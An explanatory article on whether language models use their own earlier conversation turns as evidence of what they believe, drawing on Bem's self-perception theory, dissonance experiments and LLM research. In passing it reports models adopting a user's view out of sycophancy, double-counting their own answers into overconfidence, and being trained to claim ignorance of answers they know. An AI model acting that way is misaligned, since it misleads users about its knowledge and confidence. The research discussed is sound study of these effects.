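# Language models treating their own earlier conversation turns as evidence of what they believe

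## How a language model reads its own earlier turns

A large language model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and its later answers tend to agree with those replies. A model that has given a wrong answer will often stick to it, and one that has written an essay for one side of a question may afterwards report an attitude closer to that side. People do the same, and the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that they learn their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour. Whether a language model does anything comparable depends first on what information it has when it answers again.

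Suppose a user asks a model for the latitude of a place called Ban Pa Sak and offers two options, (a) 16.8 and (b) 25.3. The model answers b. When the user asks whether it is sure, the model says yes and adds a sentence about how far north the place lies. The question comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), where each wrong option is the true latitude raised or lowered by half. Since 25.3 is about one and a half times 16.8, b is wrong. The model's defence is invented for illustration, though most people who have used a chatbot will have seen one like it.

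A person who defended b might remember having seen the place on a map or having guessed, but the model has much less to go on.

### One token at a time

All of a model's output comes from one repeated step. The model takes in a stretch of text and computes a score for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $x_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting known as the temperature, then

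$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the step again on the longer text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) describes how an experimenter can interfere with this loop by swapping the new token for another before the next step. The model then continues from the altered text.

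The model's weights and its context determine the scores. The weights are numbers that are set in training and do not change during a conversation. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next token. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the text used in training. The general information about Asian geography that the model can use is in the weights, but the user's recent question about Ban Pa Sak and the reply, b, are only in the context.

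### Turns and their labels

A conversation reaches the model as one long text divided into turns. Each turn is a single message with a role label that marks its source. OpenAI uses the labels "user" and "assistant", while the examples in Google's *Thought Signatures* use "user" and "model". Software converts these labels into special markers before the model processes the text. Developers train the model on many transcripts in this format, so it learns to continue in the assistant's voice after a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The label is also the only explicit sign that a statement such as "My answer is b" came from the model and not the user.

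The model does not run or retain anything between turns. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, a developer's program sends all the earlier messages again with the new one at the end. OpenAI can also store the history so that the program only has to send an identifier, but the earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills every earlier token as input again.

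When the user asks the second question, the model receives the latitude question under the user's label, "My answer is b" under its own, "Are you sure?" under the user's, and then a marker that opens the model's next turn. It produces the defence of b from that text and its weights.

### What survives of the first answer

To predict the next token, a language model computes several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. In the usual design, the activations at a position depend only on the weights and the text up to that position. When a transcript containing the model's earlier turns comes back with a new question at the end, the model therefore computes the same activations for the old part as it did the first time, apart from rounding differences. Providers often store these activations to avoid recomputing them, but the stored copy contains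 nothing beyond what the text and weights already determine.

This matters because the activations just before the letter b carry most of what went into the choice of b, including how close the model came to choosing a, and the calculation at later positions can draw on them. At the second question, the same network is processing the same text, so in principle it can access the information that it nearly chose a, which a stranger reading the transcript could not. Whether a model uses this information when it answers "Are you sure?" is an empirical question.

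Each transcript records the letter that was drawn but not its probability. If b scores 0.4 higher than a and the temperature is 1, the formula gives probabilities of about 60% for b and 40% for a. Over a hundred separate conversations, the model would answer b about sixty times and a about forty. "My answer is b" looks the same whether b had a probability of 60% or 99%. In the forty or so conversations where the model answered a, it would then be asked "Are you sure?" with the answer a in its own earlier turn, and it might defend that answer.

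A sampled word can therefore be the result of a random draw, with no settled view behind it. Lowering the temperature towards zero, so that the software always picks the top-scoring token, removes the randomness but doesn't give the model a settled view. The model would then answer b every time, even though the split was only 60–40.

### Whether earlier reasoning comes back

Since late 2024, many models have written out reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. If that reasoning is still in the context at the second question, the model can read the reasons and doubts behind its first answer; otherwise it has only the conclusion. Providers have changed whether they keep earlier reasoning in the context, and the defaults as of December 2026 differ by model, according to OpenAI's developer guides, Anthropic's *Thinking* and the Google guide already mentioned.

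| Provider | Only the earlier answer comes back | The earlier reasoning comes back too |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning models released before GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic | Opus models before 4.5, Sonnet models before 4.6, Haiku models up to 4.5 | Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models |
| Google | Gemini models before 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash and later, if the developer sends the encrypted reasoning back |

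Developers can override some of these defaults. OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends keeping reasoning from all turns while a task's goals and assumptions stay the same, and keeping only the current turn's reasoning once the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model, supports the same choice, and each response includes the setting that was used. Researchers can use this setting to run the same conversation with and without the earlier reasoning.

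The older arrangement also changes the activations. When the provider strips out the reasoning, the answer directly follows the question, and the model computes its activations from that shortened text, so they no longer match the ones that produced the answer. A model might have compared both latitudes at length and narrowly chosen b, but it later reads only the question followed by b, as if it had answered without reasoning. This doesn't affect a model such as GPT-4o, which writes no separate reasoning.

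Even when a model's earlier reasoning is included in its context on later turns, that reasoning is sampled text like the answer, so chance partly determined which considerations it contains. Outsiders cannot check it, because OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw reasoning and offer at most a summary, which in Anthropic's case a different model writes. An experimenter who reads a recent model's visible transcript therefore sees only part of the information available to the model.

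### Prefilled turns and fresh contexts

Most of the experiments in this field rest on two tools, and both follow from the fact that the developer's program sends the transcript.

A prefilled turn is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn, so that it looks like the model's own words. One of OpenAI's code samples for developers contains two prewritten assistant messages, the second of which names a software fault as the root cause of a problem, followed by a user's request for a plan to fix it. The model wrote neither message but receives both labeled as its own. An experimenter can use the same method to change "My answer is b" to "My answer is a", blank out the letter, or move the sentence into the user's turn, while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

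Recent models limit how experimenters can edit a conversation. Anthropic rejects a prefilled final turn on Claude 4.6 and later models, so an experimenter can no longer write the opening words of a reply and have the model finish it. Experimenters can still add completed turns further back, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how to add one that another company's model wrote. But the newest Claude models tie each piece of reasoning to the exact messages before it. If one of those messages changes, the request can fail, or the provider drops the reasoning. For GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI also removes reasoning when earlier content has changed.

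Someone who edits an early answer in a long conversation may also unintentionally delete the reasoning from every later turn. An experiment comparing the edited and unedited versions would then be testing two changes at once. Leaving in the reasoning that led to the edited answer causes another problem, because that reasoning supports the model's original answer and contradicts the new one.

A planted sentence may be one that the model would hardly ever have produced. Researchers usually measure this with surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to a token before it appeared. A token with a probability of 60% has a surprisal of about 0.5, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of about 4.6. These differences add up over a whole planted essay, so a prefilled turn can carry statistical signs that the model didn't write it, even though its label is correct.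 If a model treats planted words differently from its own, these signs are one possible reason.

A fresh context is a new conversation that contains none of the earlier turns. The model keeps nothing between requests, so an experimenter can create a fresh context by leaving out the history. A new chat in a consumer app may not qualify if the app adds notes saved from previous chats. The model has the same weights in a fresh context as in a continued conversation, so any systematic difference between its answers must come from the text it is given.

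Fresh contexts also show how often a model would agree with itself without seeing its first answer. If it picks one of two answers with 60% probability and draws its second answer independently of the first, the two will match in 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of cases. At 95% probability, they will match in about 90%. A model that repeats itself 90% of the time may therefore be heavily influenced by its first answer or not influenced at all, depending on this baseline. The second question also needs a control, because "Are you sure?" might shift the probabilities regardless of the first answer.

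Estimating those probabilities usually means asking the same question many times. Anthropic no longer lets users change the temperature on its recent models, so a researcher using them cannot request the top-scoring answer and has to repeat the question. Kumaran and colleagues had access to the scores, so they read the probabilities of a and b directly at the first answer. This measures confidence without adding anything to the transcript. Psychologists have no equivalent method, because people remember rating their own confidence.

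### Stored attitudes and contextual self-inference

Even in a fresh context, the wording of a question or the order of its options can change a model's answer, so consistent answers to a single wording are weak evidence of an attitude. Here, a stored attitude means a disposition fixed in the weights that shows up across fresh contexts and wordings. For example, a model has a stored attitude on rent control if it favours the policy in nearly all of a hundred new conversations, under ten different phrasings. If its answers vary widely or change with the phrasing, it has no stored attitude to report, and its first answer in a given conversation may depend a good deal on chance.

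Contextual self-inference means using earlier turns attributed to oneself as evidence of what one believes or prefers. It is the counterpart of what Bem proposed for people. In the latitude example, the inference would be roughly "this answer is mine, so presumably I had grounds for b." To meet the definition, the model must treat b in its own turn, but not b in the user's turn, as evidence of what it believes. Otherwise, its later answer might match the earlier one because the letter b in the conversation makes b more likely whoever wrote it, because the reply copies the way people in the training text stand by what they have said, or because the weights favour b both times. Both definitions concern what a model's answers depend on, and neither assumes that it has experiences.

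When a language model's later answers lean towards its earlier ones, is it treating its earlier turns as evidence about itself, imitating human consistency, or responding as it would to any text in the context? How much of what looks like a view formed during the conversation was already in the model's weights?

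## Bem's theory and the human experiments behind it

Bem developed his account in the 1960s to explain experiments that other psychologists had already explained differently. In these "induced compliance" experiments, a researcher gets someone to argue for a position they don't hold and then asks about their attitude, which has usually moved towards that position.

### One dollar or twenty

The older explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from 1957. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, summarise it with a person who believes X but has publicly said "not X". The person knows both facts, and they don't fit together. Festinger called this misfit dissonance and argued that people are under pressure to reduce it. Payments, threats and other reasons for making the statement do fit with having made it, so they lower the total.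 If $D$ is the sum of everything that clashes with the statement and $C$ the sum of everything that fits with it, the dissonance depends on

$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

In an invented example where $D$ is 4, a small payment adds 1 to $C$ and a large one adds 12, the ratio is 0.8 after the small payment and 0.25 after the large one. The person cannot take back the statement but can change the belief, so the theory predicts the most attitude change when the payment was barely enough to get the person to make the statement. If rewards made people like what they had said, the larger payment would change attitudes more.

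Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, and another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed the study was about the effect of expectations, and that the assistant who usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were hadn't shown up. He offered the student either one dollar or twenty to stand in. The next participant was actually an undergraduate hired for the role. A control group did the tasks but did not have to describe them to anyone.

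Afterwards, an interviewer asked each student how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The interviewer seemed to be running a separate survey for the psychology department and did not know which group the student was in. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students who received twenty dollars, and +1.35 among those who received one dollar. The difference between the two paid groups gives an effect size d of about 0.7, which is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

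Each average comes from only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped another 11, seven of them from the one-dollar group, for reasons such as suspecting the trick, refusing the money or telling the woman that the experiment was really boring. Students who resisted like this may have been the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out may have made the effect look larger.

### The person as an observer of themselves

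Bem accepted the finding but thought it could be explained without inner conflict. His self-perception theory has two postulates. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, the first is that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behaviour. The second is that when the internal signs of an attitude are weak or ambiguous, a person is in much the same position as an outsider, who has to infer the attitude from the behaviour and its circumstances.

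On this account, a student who received one dollar reasons roughly, "I told her it was fun, and a dollar is hardly a reason to lie, so I must have quite liked it." For a student who received twenty dollars, the money explains the statement, so the statement is poor evidence of enjoyment. Bem's theory makes the same prediction as Festinger's but proposes a different process. Dissonance theory assumes that the student already had a negative attitude and changed it to relieve discomfort, whereas in Bem's theory the student may have had no definite attitude until the interviewer asked for one.

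The theory therefore applies mainly to weak attitudes, and a 1981 study by Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin supports that limit. They sorted people by how well defined their views on environmentalism were, then gave them a questionnaire that brought to mind either things they had done for the environment or their lapses. People with poorly defined views then described themselves as more environmentalist after the first questionnaire than after the second, while the choice of questionnaire had little effect on those with well-defined views. Nobody in this study had to say anything false, so it is closer to plain inference from one's own past behavior than the peg-turning experiment is.

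### Outsiders who predict the answer

Bem's main evidence came from what he called interpersonal simulations. He described one condition of a dissonance experiment to outsiders and asked them to estimate the participant's attitude. In one simulation, they heard a recording of a man enthusiastically describing the peg-turning task. Those who believed he had been paid one dollar rated his enjoyment higher than did those who believed he had been paid twenty, the same pattern as in the original participants' ratings. The outsiders could not feel the man's discomfort, so knowing his behaviour and payment was enough to produce the pattern. Bem argued that the original participants might have reached their ratings in the same way.

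The simulations show that this inference is possible, but participants could have arrived at the same ratings in another way. Critics also objected that the outsiders, unlike the participants, did not know what the participants had thought before the experimenter intervened. A student who has just spent an hour turning pegs presumably has some memory of being bored. A language model may have a similar advantage over a stranger who reads its transcript.

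In a later experiment, *Attitude change and attitude attribution* (1973), each observer watched in person as one participant did a dull task and then described it insincerely. The observers' estimates of how much the participants had enjoyed the task varied with payment in much the same way as the participants' own ratings. But contrary to every theory of attribution then available, observers thought that participants with a high degree of choice had enjoyed the task least. Bem's reasoning would suggest that a freely made statement is better evidence of enjoyment. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that such estimates also depend on what observers focus on. Those who focused on the participant attributed the behaviour to the participant's motives, while those who focused on the situation attributed it to outside pressures. A simulation can therefore succeed or fail for reasons that have little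 to do with how the original participants judged themselves.

### How far observers allow for an assignment

If people judge themselves as outsiders would, it matters how outsiders treat an opinion that someone had to express. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The exam question, printed above the essay, told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to do either. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). These were the average estimates:

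| Essay | Writer chose the side | Exam question set the side |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.62 | 44.10 |
| Against Castro | 17.38 | 22.87 |

The two essays led to estimates 42 points apart when the writer had a choice of side, and 21 points apart when the exam question set it. Readers therefore made some allowance for the assignment, but the essay kept about half of its influence when one might have expected it to have none. Readers disagreed most about the writer who had to defend Castro, and the variance of their estimates was more than eight times that in any other group. Some readers seem to have largely ignored the exam question and others the essay.

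Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had missed the instruction or doubted the cover story. In a second experiment, they presented the essay as the opening speech of a college debater whose team adviser had chosen the side, and they had some readers first write an assigned speech themselves. They reported that readers in all three experiments still tended to infer an attitude from an assigned speech. Psychologists now call this correspondence bias. It may not be entirely an error, since even an assigned essay can carry some information about its writer.

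Combined with Bem's theory, the result predicts that an essay someone had to write will still shift their own attitude, but by less than one they chose to write.

### Choice, arousal and a proposed division

By then, choice was becoming central to the human experiments. Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones reported in 1967 that small payments produced more attitude change than large ones only when people felt free to refuse. When people had to comply, larger payments produced more change, as a simple reward effect would predict. The 1973 study with observers likewise found that higher pay increased liking only when the experimenter required the insincere description. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers then largely stopped varying payment and varied choice instead. In the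 standard version, the experimenter reminds some people that they are free to decline to write an essay and instructs others to write it.

Both theories predict that people's attitudes shift more when they choose to write an essay than when they are ordered to, so finding this effect doesn't favor either theory. In Festinger's account, the order is consistent with having written the essay, which reduces the dissonance. Bem argued that the order explains the essay, so the essay reveals little about the writer. Some psychologists concluded that no experiment could separate the theories, because each was flexible enough to explain the other's results.

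The most promising way to test Bem's theory against dissonance theory was to look for discomfort, which only dissonance theory requires. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. They told some people that the pill would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and others that it would do nothing. Among people given a high degree of choice about writing the essay, those who expected tension did not change their attitudes, and those who expected relaxation changed them more than those who expected no effect. Dissonance theory can explain this, because someone who blames the pill for feeling tense has no need to resolve the conflict, while someone who feels tense despite a relaxing pill has more reason to. If people merely inferred their attitudes from the essay, as Bem proposed, what they were told about the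 pill should not have affected them. Among people given little choice, attitudes did not change.

In 1977, Russell Fazio, with Zanna and Cooper, proposed that dissonance theory and Bem's theory are both right, but in different situations. They varied how far the essay's position was from the writer's own. The results favoured dissonance theory when the writer rejected the position, and Bem's theory when the writer found it acceptable but preferred another. For example, a mildly conservative student who argues for a somewhat more conservative policy has little to feel uncomfortable about but may conclude that they are more conservative than they had thought.

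The evidence for this proposal is thin, although the idea is sensible and textbook accounts often end with it. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, list the sample sizes of about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments. Linder and colleagues had 10 or 11 people per condition, Zanna and Cooper had 10, and Fazio and colleagues had 8. In a simple comparison of two groups of ten, d must be at least about 0.94 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Experiments of that size miss most moderate effects and exaggerate those they do detect. None of the roughly one hundred teams had preregistered an analysis plan.

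### The 2024 replication

Vaidis and colleagues tested the method with a far larger sample. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had found an effect of d = 2.40 with ten people per group. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis. At most universities, the students read that a committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees, which nearly all the students opposed.

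The experimenter told one group to list arguments for the fee rise, without offering them a choice. The experimenter gave a second group the same task but reminded them that it was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group, also given a free choice, wrote about other topics that a future committee might look at. All three groups then rated the statement that the university should raise its fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

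| Average score | Essay for higher fees, free to decline | Essay for higher fees, instructed | Neutral essay, free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made people feel much freer to decline, but it had no effect on their attitudes. The attitudes of the two groups that argued for higher fees differed by d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). That rules out an effect close to those in the older literature, where one meta-analysis put the average for induced compliance at 0.81.

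Students who argued for higher fees under free choice were more favourable to them afterwards than students who wrote on neutral topics, by d = 0.26, or about half a point on the nine-point scale. They still opposed the rise, with an average rating of 2.60. The neutral group's rating also went up by almost half a point from the earlier survey, so without that group for comparison, the essay's effect would have looked about twice as large as it was.

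These results make it hard to say why the students' attitudes changed. Vaidis and colleagues point out that those who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, and they take this as evidence against Bem, whose theory involves no such feelings. But the feelings could have accompanied the change without causing it. Among students who argued for higher fees by choice, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up less favourable to the rise, and these feelings did not explain the essay's effect, whereas dissonance theory predicts that discomfort drives the change.

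Vaidis and colleagues could not exclude a third possibility, that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. This idea is older than either theory. Festinger and Carlsmith cite 1950s experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King, in which people who improvised a speech against their own views changed their opinions more than people who only heard one or read a prepared text aloud. If so, the content of the arguments changes the writer's opinion, and the writer doesn't have to infer anything about themselves.

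The absence of a choice effect is also a problem for Bem's theory. Jones and Harris's readers cut their estimates by half when the writer had no choice, so students who judged their own essays in the same way should have differed somewhat between the two conditions. A partial explanation is that Jones and Harris's writers could pick a side, while the students in the replication could only decline. Students in both conditions were also told that the committee already had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted arguments in favour, so an observer who read those instructions would have a good outside explanation for the essay in either case. But then self-perception should have produced little change in either group, and it would not account for the half-point shift in both.

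### The dispute over perceived choice

Defenders of dissonance theory pointed to how free the students felt. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones noted that the instructed group's average rating of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale, so many of these students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of what the experimenter had told them. Among students who wrote for higher fees, only those who reported a high degree of freedom changed their attitudes to match the essay.

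This comparison loses the advantage of random assignment, because the experimenters controlled who received the reminder but not how free students felt. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free while writing in favor of them and also been less likely to change their attitudes, which would produce the same correlation even if choice had no effect. They add that Pauer and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and that dissonance theory does not explain the negative relationship between perceived freedom and attitude change in the neutral group.

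In response to the Harmon-Jones objection, Sleegers and colleagues concede that their instructed group felt freer than low-choice groups in most earlier studies. But they found nine studies in which the low-choice group reported even more freedom and the researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. A replication with a stricter instruction might find an effect of choice. The largest experiment so far found none, and most of the studies that did find one were very small.

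That affects the standard researchers compare language models against. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the choice instruction from the human experiments for its essay experiment on GPT-4o. It calls attitude change without choice atypical of people, although Vaidis and colleagues had found such change in people a year earlier.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

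Bem's theory also implies that people could be wrong about their own attitudes if someone gave them false evidence of their behaviour. Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested this in 2005 in a study of what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two portraits, picked the more attractive face and explained their choice with the picture in hand. On some trials, the experimenter passed them the other portrait by sleight of hand. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* explains that he slid the wrong picture across a black table, where a black backing hid the right one.

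Participants objected on only 13% of these trials. Scientific American reports that they noticed 26% of the swaps, a figure that probably includes people who mentioned it only later. In most of the other cases, participants gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. Later studies reported that such swaps could also change people's preferences and their stated political and moral views, as one would expect if people take an apparent choice as evidence of what they like.

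But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*). The pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the participant said anything, and participants often failed to report swaps they had detected. Wider pupils do not prove awareness of the swap, and some of the comparisons involved very few people. Still, a participant who defends the wrong picture may remember the right one and be too polite or too indifferent to say so. Researchers who change a model's earlier answer in the transcript face the same difficulty, because a model that defends the planted answer may also have detected the mismatch.

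## Rival explanations and what each predicts

Psychologists never fully separated dissonance theory from Bem's theory, because the two predict the same results in most experiments. Explanations of a language model's consistency also make overlapping predictions, but experimenters can edit the transcript, which gives them more ways to tell the explanations apart. If a model chose A over B earlier in a conversation and chooses A again when the user repeats the question, there are at least four possible explanations.

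### Four accounts of a repeated answer

The simplest explanation is a general context effect, in which an answer already in the conversation makes the model more likely to give the same answer, whoever wrote it. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the user's second message after Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B had answered a factual question. When the message contained the right answer, models that had been wrong often switched to it, whether or not the message also said "you are wrong". A plausible wrong answer drew models away from right ones. An objection that named no alternative made answers less stable but didn't push them toward any particular answer. All of this text was in the user's turn, so the experiment shows that an answer can sway a model that did not write it, but not whether the same words would have swayed the model more if they had been labeled as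 its own.

If contextual self-inference explains the effect, the effect requires the label that marks an earlier answer, A, as the model's own. The model treats having given A as a sign that it had grounds for A. The effect should therefore weaken when the conversation provides another explanation for the answer. For example, if the user had ordered the model to say A, the model would have no reason to conclude that it believes A.

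Consistency imitation also depends on the label, but the model doesn't infer anything about why it said A. The training text is full of people who stand by what they have said, such as witnesses under cross-examination and commenters in online arguments, and the model continues the pattern. Developers can also train models to be consistent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its description of its own behaviour correctly predicts that behaviour, and training can improve the score by changing either the description or the behaviour. A model trained this way might be consistent without imitating people, so ruling out imitation would not establish self-inference.

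Finally, the model's weights may store an attitude that favours A. They would then produce A both times, and the earlier answer would have no influence on the later one. Training can put broad dispositions into the weights. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained open-weight models on reactions written as if the model believed it was incapable. These models were roughly three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer as models that had learned the opposite belief, and the effect remained when they were playing another role. A model like this could describe its abilities consistently for a whole conversation without relying on its earlier answers.

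### What each account predicts

The table gives the prediction of each account if it were the only one at work.

| What the experimenter does | General context effect | Contextual self-inference | Consistency imitation | Stored attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the earlier answer to someone else | Same pull towards it | No pull | Little or no pull | No pull under either name |
| Lets the model choose a side, or assigns one | Same shift for the same essay | Larger shift after a free choice | Larger shift, if the model copies that human pattern | No shift, but the chosen side fits the attitude |
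| Hides the earlier answer | Pull disappears | Pull disappears | Pull disappears | Answers still agree |
| Forges the opposite answer | Moves towards the forgery | Moves towards it, if the model accepts it as its own | Moves towards it | Keeps the original answer |
| Asks in a fresh context | Agreement falls to the baseline | Agreement falls to the baseline | Agreement falls to the baseline | Agreement stays as high |

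Hiding the model's earlier answer, replacing it with a forged one, and asking again in a new conversation all help distinguish a stored attitude from the other explanations. Only a stored attitude keeps the model's answers consistent when the earlier one is missing or changed.

Attributing the model's earlier answer to a different author can separate the general context effect from self-inference and imitation. If the experimenter moves the answer into the user's turn, the model may adopt it out of sycophancy, because the user seems to hold that view. Crediting a third party is safer. Kumaran and colleagues did this in a control experiment by attributing the first answer to another language model. The answer's wording also has to stay the same. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt another source's errors more often when those errors match what they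 already consider likely. A model usually considers its own earlier answer likely, so that answer would influence it strongly even if attributed to someone else.

Self-inference and imitation are much harder to separate. Offering the model a free choice doesn't distinguish them, because its training text includes decades of textbooks reporting that people change their attitudes more after choosing freely. Telling the model that a coin toss decided its earlier answer would make that answer worthless as evidence of belief, but a model that imitates sensible people would disregard the answer too. A more promising approach is to vary how informative the earlier answer is about the model's beliefs and see whether its influence on later answers rises and falls accordingly.

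These predictions all concern one question asked twice, or an essay followed by a question on the same topic. When the two questions differ, even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted a yes or no answer to questions such as "Is chess a sport?" in the earlier turns of 22 open-weight models, then asked a different question on the same topic. A planted yes made a second yes more likely in 12% to 100% of question pairs, depending on the model. It can reasonably make a second yes less likely in some pairs, since someone who has called chess a sport might be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in one small Qwen3 model, the share of pairs where a planted yes made a second yes more likely rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong changed only the system prompt, from one describing a survey respondent to one describing an assistant.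 None of the four accounts predicts this change without further assumptions.

### Why several accounts can be true together

Each account may explain part of the effect. Suppose a model choosing between A and B picks A in 60% of fresh contexts, so that two independent answers agree 52% of the time. Suppose also that when the transcript includes the first answer, the second agrees with it in 70% of cases if the first is credited to a stranger and in 90% if it is credited to the model. In this invented example, the weights alone account for 52 percentage points of agreement, the presence of the first answer adds 18, and crediting it to the model adds another 20. Those last 20 points could come from self-inference, imitation or both.

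Imitation and self-inference can also describe the same process, because imitation explains where a habit came from and self-inference explains what the model's answer depends on. A model that learns to predict text by people who draw conclusions from their own conduct may have to learn to draw similar conclusions, in which case it would have acquired self-inference by imitation.

All four accounts work through next-token prediction, so the fact that a model only predicts the next token doesn't count against self-inference. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to critics saying that a model "just" does this without specifying which capacity it is supposed to lack. Self-inference involves a fairly specific capacity, which is to give an earlier answer more weight when it is better evidence of what the model believes.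 In simple cases, we can calculate how much weight the answer deserves.

### How much an earlier answer should count

Suppose a model is 70% confident in A and 30% in B. It is calibrated, meaning answers it holds with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It says A, and the user asks again. The transcript now contains "My answer is A" in the model's own turn.

Its confidence should still be 70%. The model said A because of the question and its weights, and it still has both. Let $I$ be this information and $S$ the statement "My answer is A". Since the statement has no connection with the truth except through $I$,

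$$P(\text{A is right} \mid I, S) = P(\text{A is right} \mid I) = 0.70$$

This is also true if the software drew A at random from the 70–30 split, because the draw adds only chance. But suppose the model treats the sentence as an independent witness who is right 70% of the time. It would then calculate

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

The model's confidence has gone up by 14 points although it has learned nothing. If it counted the same answer once more, its confidence would reach 93%. A stranger with no view on whether A or B was right could reasonably go from 50% to 70% on reading the model's answer. The model is wrong to make the same update, because its confidence already reflects the information that the answer gives the stranger. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von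 der Wense, 2026) is one of the papers that measure overconfidence of this general kind.

In many real cases, a report is only partly independent of earlier ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out the exact weights for a simple case. A source issues three reports on a yes-or-no fact, each with a 65% chance of being right, and the correlation between their errors varies. The table shows how much three agreeing reports should count as evidence, and the confidence they justify for someone who starts at 50%.

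| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

No single rule is correct for all four rows. Shao and colleagues gave models reports from two such sources, along with the correlation, and sometimes added an instruction to count each source only once. The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when the reports were copies and worsened them by about as much when the errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly, so they ignored real evidence when the errors were independent. Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers would also discard evidence whenever those answers contain something new.

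A model's earlier answer gives it new information if the answer came from reasoning the model can no longer see. Suppose a model reasoned at length about a question and concluded A, and its reasoned answers to such questions are right 90% of the time. The provider then removed the reasoning and left only the answer. If a quick look at the question now leaves the model 55% confident in A, it should raise its confidence to about 90%. (Treating the quick look and the long reasoning as independent would give 92%, which is slightly too high because both draw on the same knowledge.) The model is then right to stick with A, though an observer might mistake this for stubbornness.

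If the reasoning is still in the context, the model can reassess it, and the conclusion adds no evidence beyond the steps that led to it. The model may still rely mostly on the conclusion. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Written reasoning usually made the answers more accurate, but it made the probability of the final answer a worse guide to whether that answer was right. As the reasoning settled on a conclusion, that probability increasingly reflected agreement with the model's own text. In one example, a model became increasingly confident that a length was 3 inches when it was 2. Agreement among ten separately generated answers remained a good guide, presumably because the model generated each one without seeing the others.

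In the opposite case, an early answer deserves no weight because the model gave it before it had the facts. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) compares a task given in one message with the same task spread over several turns, where the model replies before it has seen everything. By the last turn the user has supplied the same evidence either way, so any given final answer should be equally likely in both formats. The paper calls it "self-anchored drift" when the model's early guesses pull its answer away from that evidence.

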